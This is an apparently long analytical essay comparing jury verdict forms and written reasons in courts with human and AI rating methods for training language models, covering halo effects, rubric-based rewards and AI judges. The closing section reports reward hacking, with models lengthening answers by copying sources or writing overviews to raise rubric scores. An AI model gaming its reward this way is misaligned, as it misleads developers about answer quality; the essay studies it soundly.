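American criminal judges have worried about the opposite problem, that separate answers will force jurors into a conclusion they don't want. Their warning about reaching guilt "step by step" comes from *United States v. Spock* (1969), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Benjamin Spock, the author of a famous book on raising babies, and four other men were charged with conspiring to help young Americans resist the draft during the Vietnam War. The trial judge gave the jury ten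 questions in addition to the general verdict, over the defendants' objections. The jury convicted four of the five.

The First Circuit set aside the convictions, ordering an acquittal for Spock and one other defendant on separate grounds and a new trial for the remaining two because of the questions. It reasoned that a judge can direct a verdict against a defendant in a civil case when the evidence is one-sided enough, but may not order a conviction in a criminal case, however strong the evidence. A series of questions that each seem to demand an answer against the defendant comes close to ordering a conviction, because a juror who would have resisted convicting "in the large" may give in one step at a time.

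The prosecution pointed out that the jurors were supposed to answer the questions only after finding someone guilty. The First Circuit doubted that a jury having difficulty would keep to that order, especially because the trial judge had said the questions would help explain the issues. Nepveu notes that the questions mostly restated the charge, so one might have expected them to make the verdict more accurate. The court was apparently willing to give up some accuracy to preserve the jury's freedom to acquit.

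That freedom includes nullification, which means acquitting a guilty person because the law or the punishment seems unjust. Nobody can appeal an acquittal, so jurors can always nullify. The judges in Spock's case called the jury "the conscience of the community" and said it must be able to consider more than logic. Kansas's supreme court went further and banned special questions in criminal trials, to protect the jury's power to decide "in the teeth of the law and the facts".

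Courts are inconsistent about jurors' power to nullify. Sood notes that most courts refuse to tell jurors the power exists, and some judges say they have a duty to prevent its use. It is odd to choose a verdict form for every criminal trial to protect a power that judges try to keep jurors from using. Researchers also think nullification is rare, whereas the prosecution has to prove every element in every trial. A form that lets jurors acquit against the evidence also lets them convict undetected when an element has not been proved.

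A defender of nullification could reply that it matters even if it is rare, because prosecutors may drop oppressive charges they expect a jury to reject. Best and Donohue give a civil example of juries rejecting a rule before the states did. Most American states used to deny all compensation to a plaintiff who was even slightly at fault. Juries widely ignored that rule, and by the mid-1990s 46 states had abandoned it. But juries can use the same power to ignore a law that protects an unpopular group.

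The judges in Spock also assumed that a juror works forward from the answers to the verdict and then feels forced to accept it. Coherence-based reasoning makes this doubtful. If Simon is right, a juror who dislikes the verdict will tend to find one of the steps unproved. The comparative negligence juries apparently did much the same when they found the plaintiff 45% at fault. A merciful juror could then still acquit, but the form would contain a false finding that the prosecution had failed to prove something. The questions would do more harm to a merciful juror who is too scrupulous to call a fact unproved in order to spare someone.

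Courts still cite the case, though they don't always reach the same result. The same court, the First Circuit, decided in *Heald v. Mullaney* that special questions had not made a state trial in Maine fundamentally unfair. In *United States v. Manning* (2025), the Ninth Circuit repeated the warning about leading a reluctant juror step by step. According to Syfert, a legal research site, a footnote in that decision acknowledges that some people doubt whether general verdicts help defendants.

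### What 1,600 people expected

Sood examined that doubt in a national survey of more than 1,600 people, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, law professors and members of the public who could serve on a jury. Sood asked how much they supported general verdicts and special verdicts in criminal cases. "Special" here again means the hybrid form.

| Group | People | Form preferred on average | Size of the preference, in standard deviations |
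|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors | 246 | General | 1.24 |
| Judges | 292 | General | 0.50 |
| Public defenders | 200 | Special | 0.60 |
| Private defence lawyers | 249 | Special | 0.44 |
| Jury-eligible citizens | 137 | Special | 0.25 |

Defence lawyers favoured special verdicts and prosecutors opposed them, the opposite of what one would expect if the questions pushed jurors towards guilt. Even judges and prosecutors did not, on average, think that special verdicts would harm defendants, which is the reason courts usually give for avoiding them. Judges were also close to neutral about special verdicts in Sood's data, at around 3 on a five-point scale, so they seem more attached to the existing form than hostile to the alternative.

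The survey measured expectations, and most respondents had little evidence for theirs because criminal courts seldom use such forms. Defence lawyers may have based their prediction on the usual view of special verdicts in civil trials. Their prediction matched the first of Sood's later experiments, in which jurors who answered questions acquitted more often. Neither the survey nor that experiment tested a case like Spock's, in which nearly every fact is admitted and acquittal depends on conscience.

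### Raters who like the answer

Psychologists have known for a century about the halo effect, in which people's overall impression of someone affects how they rate that person's separate traits. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) showed students one of two interviews with the same college instructor, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm interview liked his appearance, mannerisms and accent more, although these were the same in both. They denied that their liking for him had affected those ratings. A company therefore can't rely on asking its raters whether they have this problem.

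The same thing can happen when people judge AI models. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo, 2023) compared model answers written in more and less assertive styles, and found that raters underestimated the rate of factual errors in the assertive ones. A confident reply to the patient on warfarin could get a better score for accuracy just because it sounds as if a doctor wrote it.

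High correlations between criteria don't prove a halo, because the criteria themselves may be related. In HelpSteer2 (2024), a public dataset from Zhilin Wang and colleagues, scores for helpfulness and correctness correlate at about 0.94, where 1 would mean they always rise and fall together, but wrong answers are usually unhelpful. Helpfulness hardly correlates with verbosity in the same data, so the raters weren't giving every criterion the same score. To separate the two explanations, a company could change one feature of an answer and leave the rest alone. If raters call the ibuprofen answer safer after the company improves only its layout, their liking for the answer has affected the safety score.

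A halo also makes a long rubric less useful than it looks. Suppose each score contains some error, and liking makes the errors on any two criteria correlate at r. Averaging n scores then removes only as much error as averaging this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With ten criteria and a correlation of 0.5, the company pays for ten judgments but removes only as much error as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent judgments would.

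Raters may also deliberately give feedback that they think will produce the result they want. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool tested this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) with a bargaining game in which one player offers to share some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People who knew that their choices would train an AI system rejected more unfair offers, giving up money to teach it fairness. Although they were not labelling answers, raters with strong views on politics or religion have a similar reason to mark an answer down for its effect on the model.

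Keeping raters uninformed has the same drawback as blindfolding a jury. Suppose a company has raters score answers from 1 to 5 and discards everything below 4. A rater who thinks 3 means "good enough" will reject hundreds of answers without knowing it, much as Wisconsin's juries gave nothing to plaintiffs they probably meant to give half. If the company announces the pass mark, some raters will raise a 3 to a 4 for an answer they like. The company has a fair chance of noticing this, because scores will bunch at 4, as the juries' percentages bunched just below 50%. The misunderstanding would be much harder to detect, because the scores don't show whether a rater who gave a 3 thought the answer was good enough.

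## Do written reasons improve a judgment or only make it checkable?

When a score doesn't show what the rater meant, an obvious remedy is to ask for written reasons, much as Spain does with its juries. Written reasons make a judgment easier to check, even when they poorly describe how someone reached it. There is less evidence that they improve the judgment, and the best evidence comes from people who wrote their reasons before deciding.

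### Spanish jurors have to explain themselves

Spain restored jury trials with a 1995 law. The judge gives the nine jurors a list of yes-or-no questions about what happened, whether anything excuses it, and what might make the crime more or less serious. They vote on each question and record the count. A finding against the accused needs seven votes, while one in the accused's favour needs only five. The jurors then decide whether the accused is guilty of each charge. Finally, they write a short statement explaining which evidence they relied on and why it convinced them. A court clerk with legal training can help them write it, and the judge reviews the result.

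Some of these statements are very good. Burd and Hans quote one from a stabbing trial in which the defence had claimed an accident. The jurors explained that the number and type of wounds showed there had been a struggle, and that the defendant was so much bigger than the victim that a knife was unnecessary. A judge can compare each of those points with the evidence. But in another trial, the jury's whole reason for an acquittal was "witnesses". Austrian jurors, who get no help with their reasons, sometimes write only "evidence".

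Spanish judges disagreed about how much jurors had to write. Some wanted a detailed account of how the jury had weighed the evidence, while others accepted a general reference to the evidence. At one point in the early years, courts found more than half of reasoned verdicts inadequate. One jury acquitted after answering ninety-eight questions, many of which combined several claims. A court reversed the acquittal because the jurors had not fully explained their decision.

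That seems harsh, because a doubt is harder to explain than a belief. A juror who acquits may have nothing to cite except evidence that wasn't convincing enough. Thaman (2011) suggested in *Should Criminal Juries Give Reasons for Their Verdicts?* that Spanish-style reasons might reduce wrongful convictions in the United States. But Burd and Hans note that Thaman doesn't ask juries to give reasons for acquittals.

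Spain's Supreme Court has settled on requiring only a brief explanation from jurors and letting the trial judge fill gaps in it, a position that Igartua Salaverría criticises in *La motivación del veredicto tergiversada en la jurisprudencia del Tribunal Supremo*. The judge can also ask the jury to try again. In one case described in the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), the judge returned the jury's record for lack of reasons and told the jurors why. This is slower, but the jurors supply the missing reasons themselves.

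### Four yeses in a Belgian murder trial

Richard Taxquet was one of eight people tried in Liège for the 1991 murder of a Belgian politician. The jury answered thirty-two questions, only four of them about Taxquet. It found him guilty of the murder and of attempting to murder the politician's partner, and found both crimes premeditated. The court sentenced him to twenty years.

The question about the murder covered anyone who had carried it out, given essential help, or incited it with gifts, threats or public speeches, so a "yes" didn't show which of these the jurors thought Taxquet had done. The single question about Apple's five patents had the same fault.

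In *Case of Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that Taxquet's jury trial was unfair. The court required that the accused and the public be able to understand the verdict, even if the jury gives no reasons. It named several safeguards that can help, such as guidance from the judge, precise questions and an appeal. The questions put to Taxquet's jury used the same wording for every defendant and mentioned no specific facts, and he had no ordinary right of appeal. The court contrasted his trial with that of Maurice Papon in France, whose jury had answered 768 questions.

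The lack of reasons also hid a possible error. An anonymous informer had accused Taxquet, who never had a chance to question him. The court said it was impossible to tell whether the conviction rested on the informer's claims.

Six years later, in *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a verdict with much less explanation. A mother had killed her five children. The psychiatric experts changed their minds during the trial and agreed that she had been unable to control her actions, but the jury convicted her without saying why it disagreed. The court held by ten votes to seven that she could understand the verdict. It reasoned that her mental state had been central to the trial, so a guilty verdict had to mean that the jurors thought her responsible. The sentencing judgment also mentioned how cold-bloodedly she had acted.

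This explains what the jurors concluded better than it explains why they rejected the experts' opinion. Professional judges had drafted the sentencing judgment. They had discussed the sentence with the jurors but had not attended the deliberations on guilt. Since 2009, Belgian judges have helped juries write their main reasons after the verdict. Sverre Erik Jebens, one of the judges in Taxquet's case, doubted that reasons written this way truly reflect the jurors' opinions.

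### The reasons people give may not be the real ones

Burd and Hans think reasoned verdicts are oversold, mainly because people often decide first and look for reasons afterwards. They describe a study in which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked people about disturbing acts, such as consensual incest between siblings, and then challenged each reason people gave for calling the acts wrong. Many people ran out of reasons and admitted they were dumbfounded.

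People can also be sincerely wrong about their reasons. In a study Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

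A judge can check whether the evidence supports a verdict without knowing what caused the verdict. If jurors say that the wounds suggest a struggle, the judge can check whether they do, even if the jurors convicted because they disliked the defendant. Likewise, if a shopper says that the right-hand pair of stockings has a finer knit, anyone can compare the pairs and see that it doesn't. Burd and Hans therefore go too far when they conclude that whether judicial review helps depends largely on getting the jurors' "real" reasons.

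But the judge wouldn't discover the dislike, because a prejudiced juror can usually find some respectable evidence to cite. Trained judges may be especially good at this. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) reports experiments in which improper influences affected the decisions of serving Chinese judges, who could justify the results with a range of legal techniques. Written reasons are therefore better at exposing a judgment that has no support than a biased one that has some.

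Burd and Hans knew of no experiment that directly compared reasoned, special and general verdicts, so their preference for general verdicts also rests on indirect evidence. The later experiment on the maid's case adds only a little evidence, because it didn't directly compare jurors who wrote reasons with jurors who only named a winner.

### Writing the reasons first

Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested whether writing reasons can keep a bias from affecting a decision. The participants were again judges serving in China, some of whom received material designed to make them dislike the defendant. The material had significantly less effect on judges who had to write their reasons before deciding than on those who decided without writing first.

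In another experiment, Liu made judges spend time deliberating before they decided, which had a similar effect. Writing may therefore help mostly because it slows people down. If so, a compulsory pause would take less effort than writing, but it would leave no reasons to check. Spanish jurors write their reasons after voting, so they would benefit only if knowing that they must explain themselves makes them more careful before they vote.

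Liu also found that judges who delegated the writing, as many do to law clerks, became more biased. AI makes delegation easier. Liu and Li (2024) argue that a judge who decides first, has an AI model draft the reasoning and then revises it may become more attached to the original view. Their experiment with judges gave mixed evidence for this. A rater who asks a chatbot to justify a label is doing much the same thing, and the company may end up with a persuasive explanation from which it learns nothing about the rater.

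Having to give reasons can also change what people base a decision on. Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making* summarises a study in which judges who wrote justifications kept closer to formal legal rules and relied less on their sense of fairness. Whether that is an improvement depends on how good the rules are. Raters who must write reasons might similarly favour whatever is easiest to defend in a sentence, such as the number of sources an answer lists, and give less weight to things that are harder to explain, such as a condescending tone.

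### What a judge can do with the jury's answers

Findings can help a court even when jurors give no reasons for them. Suppose the maid sues over two remarks, and the jury awards her $20,000 for the remark to the country club manager and $10,000 for the remark to a neighbour. If an appeal court decides the law protected the remark to the neighbour, it can remove the $10,000 and leave the rest. If the jury had awarded a single $30,000 sum, the court would probably have to order a new trial.

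Findings also expose contradictions. In each row of this table, the jury gives a general verdict for the maid and answers the four questions about a defamatory statement, injury, malice and truth. The last column gives the judge's options under Rule 49(b).

| The jury's answers | Problem | What the judge can do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes, no | None | Enter judgment for the maid |
| Yes, yes, no, no | The answers fit together, but without malice she should lose | Enter judgment for her employer, send the jury back, or order a new trial |
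| No, yes, yes, no | A statement that nobody made can't have injured her, and without one she should lose | Send the jury back or order a new trial |

When only the finding on malice conflicts with the verdict, a judge who enters judgment for the employer assumes that the jurors meant that finding and misapplied the law. They may instead have misunderstood "malice". Sending them back to deliberate lets them say which, and it is much cheaper than a new trial, but it works only while the jurors are still available. It also shows them which answer to change if they want the maid to win. A new trial avoids guessing what they meant but discards everything they got right.

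The answers in a pure special verdict can conflict with each other, even though there is no overall verdict for them to contradict. In Gallick v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad (1963), a jury found that a railway's negligence over a stagnant pool had led to a worker's infected insect bite, but also that the railway had no reason to expect such a bite. The US Supreme Court said judges must try to reconcile such answers if a fair reading allows it.

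The drawback is that each question or explanation gives the losing side something else to appeal, such as the wording, a contradiction or, in Spain, a thin explanation. Burd and Hans mention two cases, from 1988 and 1990, in which the US Supreme Court overturned death sentences because the written questions implied or required that jurors be unanimous about mitigating circumstances, meaning facts that favour a lighter sentence. A form with no questions would have avoided those appeals, but jurors could have made the same mistake in private. Extra appeals are reasonable when they correct real errors, but much harder to justify when a defendant loses an acquittal because the jurors wrote too little.

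### Three uses for a rater's reasons

Suppose a rater compares two answers about ibuprofen, prefers the one that leaves out the bleeding risk, and has to explain why. This requirement might make the rater notice the missing warning and change the label. If it doesn't, the rater might write "clear, and gives the right dose", and a pharmacist who reads this can see that the rater never considered bleeding. The developer can also train a model on the explanation. Evidence for one of these three benefits is not evidence for the others.

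In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), Tyler McDonnell and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search, and required some of them to copy out a passage that supported their judgment. Over about 10,000 judgments, asking for the passage made the labels more reliable, and experienced workers took hardly any longer. Copying a passage resembles the Spanish requirement to name the evidence, and it is easier than writing an argument. But it won't work as well when an answer's fault is an omission, such as a missing warning, because the rater has no passage to copy.

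Written reasons can also correct a wrong guess about what a label means. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, whose raters explained their preferences. A user had written "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and both answers politely asked what this meant. The raters preferred one because the other sounded dismissive when it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. The preferred answer was also longer, so a developer with only the label might wrongly conclude that raters like detail.

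Bell and colleagues used such reasons to write principles for training a model. An AI model turned each reason into one or more general principles, and the researchers grouped similar ones and summarised each group. They then checked how often each principle predicted the raters' actual choices when it was relevant. This partly guards against the problem Nisbett and Wilson found, because a reason that people often give but rarely act on will predict their choices poorly.

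The researchers took the five best principles from this process and added five from a survey in which people described how AI should behave in general. For comparison, they derived ten principles from preference labels alone. Of 51 people who compared the two lists, 41 personally preferred the one based on reasons and survey answers. Forty-three thought that list had the stronger moral grounding, while two thought the other did.

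These numbers may be weaker evidence for collecting reasons than they appear, because the survey answers could account for most of the effect. All 70 comments that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the combined list. Only 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons contained words about fairness, compared with 11.5% of the survey answers. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the combined list did no better, and the principles derived from labels alone scored slightly higher on fairness. A list built only from raters' reasons would have shown how much the reasons contributed.

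The researchers also trained a model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of answers from the model trained on the combined list and 37% from the other. The difference is large, but again the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the survey.

Zhilin Wang and colleagues used written feedback as training text in *HelpSteer3* (2025). People wrote comments on AI answers, and others edited the answers to follow the comments. The researchers trained one model to write such comments and another to make the edits, then used both to revise a third model's drafts. Their best system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult requests, against 90.4 for OpenAI's o1-preview. The comments were useful because they specified what the editing model should change, whether or not they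 had made anyone's ratings more accurate. Part of the gain also came from the edits and the extra computation used for each answer.

### How much is left to the rater?

A company may give its raters a list of principles and still not know how far the labels follow it. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, proposed a way to measure this. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o judge which of two answers fitted each principle better, or whether neither did. The results for each pair of answers fall into one of three categories:

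- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some favour the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

Raters have to use their own judgment when the principles conflict or favor neither answer. When every relevant principle favors the same answer, Buyl and colleagues call a rater's choice of the other one arbitrary. They applied this test to two public sets of safety labels, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University.

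| Labels | How often raters went against a consensus |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 28.9% |
| Peking University, overall preference | 14.4% |
| Peking University, more helpful answer | 20.0% |
| Peking University, safer answer | 14.0% |

The principles conflicted in only 15% to 20% of pairs. Buyl and colleagues used those pairs to work out which principles the raters prioritized. They gave each principle a weight, much as the Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer a score, and chose the weights that best matched the raters' choices. Anthropic's raters gave high priority to rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism and sexism, and low priority to being helpful. This is roughly what you would expect, since Anthropic collected these labels to make its models less harmful rather than more helpful.

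Two reward models trained on the Anthropic labels learned priorities similar to the raters', ranking 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles in a different order. But training language models with those reward models brought them no closer to the raters. The language models differed from the raters on 71% and 44% of pairs after the training, compared with 69% and 39% before. The researchers measured this by asking each language model which of two answers it preferred, so the models may have learned more from the raters than their stated preferences show.

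"Arbitrary" is also a harsh word for the raters' choices. Anthropic had largely let its raters use their own intuitions about harm, so they weren't disobeying these 21 principles. GPT-4o could also have misjudged which answer a principle favoured. Its own preferences went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that consensus came from its own judgments. The 28.9% therefore includes careless labels, GPT-4o's mistakes, and choices made for good reasons that the list leaves out.

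Written reasons would help separate these explanations. If a rater rejects the answer that the principles favour and writes that its dose is wrong, a pharmacist can check. If the rater is right, the company should keep the label and perhaps add a principle about accuracy.

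## Do AI systems learn better from judgments split into parts?

In most comparisons, models have improved more when their judges worked from separate criteria than when the judges scored each answer as a whole. But much of the benefit seems to come from showing the judge the criteria, and an AI judge that reads the list and then gives one overall score has often done as well as one that scores each item. A model trained on a list can also learn to satisfy more of it while its answers get worse, a danger with no parallel in the jury experiments.

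People did the judging in the earliest of these studies, but AI models do most of it now, often using criteria that another AI model wrote. Human raters and AI judges make different mistakes, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

### From a checklist to a reward

The developer starts with a list of criteria for each prompt. The model in training writes several answers, and a judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion. The developer then combines the decisions into one number, the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the usual formula, a weighted sum:

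reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the list is.

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and criteria about avoiding a likely mistake 0.9. The table shows two answers for the patient on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen, scored with those weights.

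| Criterion | Weight | Long answer, no warning | Short answer, only the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Avoids false statements | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the patient to check with a pharmacist | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Explains how ibuprofen relieves pain | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Gives the usual dose | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Points out of 3.2 | | 2.2 | 1.9 |
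| Reward | | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The more dangerous answer scores higher, even though the missing warning has the largest weight on the list. Gunjal and colleagues had the model write 16 answers to each prompt, and their training method made an answer more likely if it scored above the group's average. If these two answers were the whole group, training would make the model less likely to mention bleeding. A single preference label contains much less information than ten yes-or-no decisions, but a rater who knew about the bleeding risk would have picked the safer answer.

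### When people judged the parts

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a chatbot called Sparrow with 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. Raters tried to make the chatbot break one rule and then recorded whether it had. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) compared this method with using a single general rule against harmful statements. They collected 1,078 conversations, about half aimed at a specific rule and half at the general one, and had other raters judge every conversation on every rule.

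Raters agreed more about whether a conversation had broken any of the specific harm rules (0.53) than about whether it had broken the general one (0.37), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 0.53 slightly overstates agreement on the specific rules, because two raters count as agreeing even if one saw a threat and the other a stereotype. Raters can also agree and be wrong, as the example of the checklist that omits drug interactions showed.

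Glaese and colleagues then trained two classifiers to predict whether a conversation had broken any rule. One considered each rule separately, and the other gave a single verdict of safe or unsafe. The first scored 0.85 and the second 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With half the training data, the gap widened, with scores of 0.81 and 0.69. This suggests that merging separate answers before training makes a classifier worse at predicting violations, although the two classifiers also differed in design. The experiment didn't compare ways of questioning raters, because both classifiers learned from the same rule-by-rule labels.

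The general rule was still useful. When people looked for any kind of harm, in at least 19 of 566 conversations they found harms that none of the specific rules covered.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They had the same group of workers give two kinds of feedback on a model's answers to factual questions. The workers marked each irrelevant or repetitive passage, each false or unsupported statement, and any missing information. They also compared four answers in pairs and said which was better overall. Each task took about six minutes per question, and workers agreed more about each kind of error than about which answer was better.

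The overall preferences were also harder to learn from. A reward model trained on them predicted the workers' choices only 57% of the time, while one trained to judge completeness was right 71% of the time. Wu and colleagues then trained one language model on each kind of feedback. The model trained on separate errors made fewer factual mistakes and left out less information.

The model had trained on those faults, so overall quality is the fairer test. On 200 questions, workers preferred the model trained on separate errors 30.5% of the time (61 wins) and the one trained on preferences 24.5% of the time (49 wins), and called the rest ties. Chance could easily produce a gap that size. But even matching the second model would be a respectable result for the first, because only the second had trained on overall preferences.

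Wu and colleagues changed two things at once by having workers record both the type and the location of each error. In a separate experiment, an automatic tool scored text for toxicity alone. Scoring the text sentence by sentence instead of all at once lowered the toxicity score from 0.130 to 0.081. Locating faults can therefore help even when judgments aren't split into criteria, and it may account for part of the gain in the main experiment. Verdict-form experiments have no equivalent, because they never ask jurors to mark which sentence of testimony was false.

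How much a developer gains from separate questions also depends on who answers them. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examined scores for 1,600 summaries on four criteria. The crowd workers' four scores were so closely correlated that they were nearly the same score given four times. Experts and two AI judges distinguished the criteria much better, although the criteria that tended to rise and fall together were different for the experts and the AI judges.

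A high correlation between the parts and the whole can also be a good sign. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), people compared pairs of speech samples on five qualities and also said which they preferred overall. A flexible formula predicted the overall choice correctly 92.1% of the time, and adding up the five answers with equal weights did at least as well. On English–Spanish comparisons, where raters agreed less, equal weights were right 82.6% of the time.

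In the maid's case, by contrast, separate questions changed the result. The speech raters also gave an overall preference, so they could keep their separate ratings consistent with it. Adding up the ratings also lets a strength offset a weakness, which the maid's verdict form did not allow. The criteria may matter less than how the developer combines them.

### AI judges take over the checklist

OpenAI used separate judgments to solve a problem with its human labels. When people mentioned self-harm, some raters favoured answers that gave an American suicide hotline number, which is useless in other countries. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) rewrote the company's policy as true-or-false statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". An AI grader estimated the chance that each statement was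 true. The researchers weighted and combined these estimates so that a good refusal scored above a judgmental one, and both scored above an answer with forbidden content. They then added the result to an ordinary reward model's helpfulness score.

The trained model scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels. The two were about equally safe, but the model trained on human labels refused more harmless requests. The researchers needed to label only 518 answers themselves, which they used to refine the grader's instructions.

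This is good evidence for the whole method but poor evidence for splitting judgments, because Mu and colleagues replaced the human raters as well as the overall judgment. The method also depends on the grader. The largest one they tried was right about 94% of the time, and the smallest 44%.

Gunjal and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a rubric. They trained a model on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge its answers. Other AI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually from a reference answer. The researchers tested the trained model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. With their best method, the model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a plain score from 1 to 10. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was 7%.

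A smaller experiment shows where the medical gain came from. The judge gave each answer one overall score in every row below, and the rows differ only in the information the judge had.

| What the judge could see besides the question and answer | Trained model's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
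| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| An AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone produced nearly all the gain that the weakest rubric did. Much of the benefit apparently comes from telling a small judge what a good answer should contain, and a rubric is one way to do that. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so it probably favours models trained on them. The gain was much smaller on the science questions, which don't have this bias.

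*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) offers a closer comparison between split and overall scores, because the same AI judge gave both. A large model wrote checklists for 130,000 user requests by looking at answers of varying quality and listing ways they could fail. It then scored pairs of answers on each item from 0 to 100, while programs checked items such as whether a text contained a particular word. The researchers used the weighted average of these scores to pick the better answer in each pair, and trained a smaller model on those preferences.

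| Test | Before training | Checklist | Same judge, no checklist | Holistic reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench (all requirements met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 |
| IFEval (format instructions) | 77.3 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 76.0 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 36.2 | 28.8 | 44.8 |

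The checklist beat the same judge without one on all five tests. It also beat Skywork, a leading reward model that gives one overall score, on the first three tests, which measure whether an answer follows explicit instructions. Checklists suit those tests because a request for three paragraphs in French already contains the items to check. On the two tests of general requests, Skywork did slightly better on one and much better on the other. It was also better at recognising unsafe answers, picking the right answer from a pair 93% of the time, compared with 71% for the checklists.

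### One score, with the list in view

The rubric method that did best for Gunjal and colleagues had the judge read all the criteria and then give a single score from 1 to 10. It worked better overall than a weighted sum, and it closely resembles a question trail. Criteria written for each question did better than a fixed list of generic ones, such as "the response is concise". That agrees with the jury experiments on fact-based questions, although those showed better understanding rather than better verdicts.

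Researchers have also tested AI judges without training a model on their scores. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) asked four AI judges whether reference material supported an answer. On one set of questions, all four were 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate when they judged the answer as a whole than when they broke it into separate claims. Most of the gap came from answers with only partial support. On another set, every judge was at least as accurate when it broke the answer into claims.

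Good judgments of the parts can produce a poor overall result if they are combined badly. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) measured how closely two AI judges' rankings matched people's rankings. When separate criteria replaced an overall judgment in one task, the match fell from 0.536 to 0.167 for one judge and from 0.470 to 0.166 for the other. The researchers had used a very strict rule under which disagreement on a single criterion could disrupt the comparison.

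Some evidence favours split judgments over overall scores. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), AI judges looked for planted failures in the work of AI research agents, and every judge tested found more of them when it judged in finer detail. Adding explicit criteria improved every judge's assessments of the agents' final reports, by as much as 34 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benefit was less reliable when the judges read a long record of how an agent had worked, probably because they had to track more evidence and more kinds of error at once.

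AI judges can also be reliable on individual criteria. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), two people checked 852 criteria for software designs and agreed on 89.6% of them, while an AI judge agreed with a person on 89.9%. These figures measure agreement on whether an answer meets each criterion, so they don't show that meeting all the criteria makes a good design.

Some researchers apply lessons from human raters to AI judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had its AI judges consider one criterion at a time, partly because of the halo effect in human ratings, although it also cites related effects in AI judges. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends separate questions for human raters because people disagree about what words like "helpful" mean. This reason may apply less to an AI judge, which interprets the same word in much the same way every time, but its interpretation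 could be consistently wrong.

### Higher scores and worse answers

A scoring form is much easier to exploit in AI training than at trial. Lawyers who know the questions in advance can shape their arguments to fit, but the jury fills in its form only once, so they can't try thousands of versions on the same jury and keep the ones that work. A model in training writes many answers, and whatever raises the score becomes more common.

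In a 2023 test, Wu and colleagues removed the reward for relevance, one of the three they used. The model's answers became about three quarters longer because it copied large amounts of text from its sources, and its completeness score rose sharply. The checklist researchers found that their model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so they added a requirement to every checklist that the response be direct and stay on topic.

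Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the developer wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied it in medicine and science. The team, which included three of the *Rubrics as Rewards* researchers, distinguished two ways it can happen.

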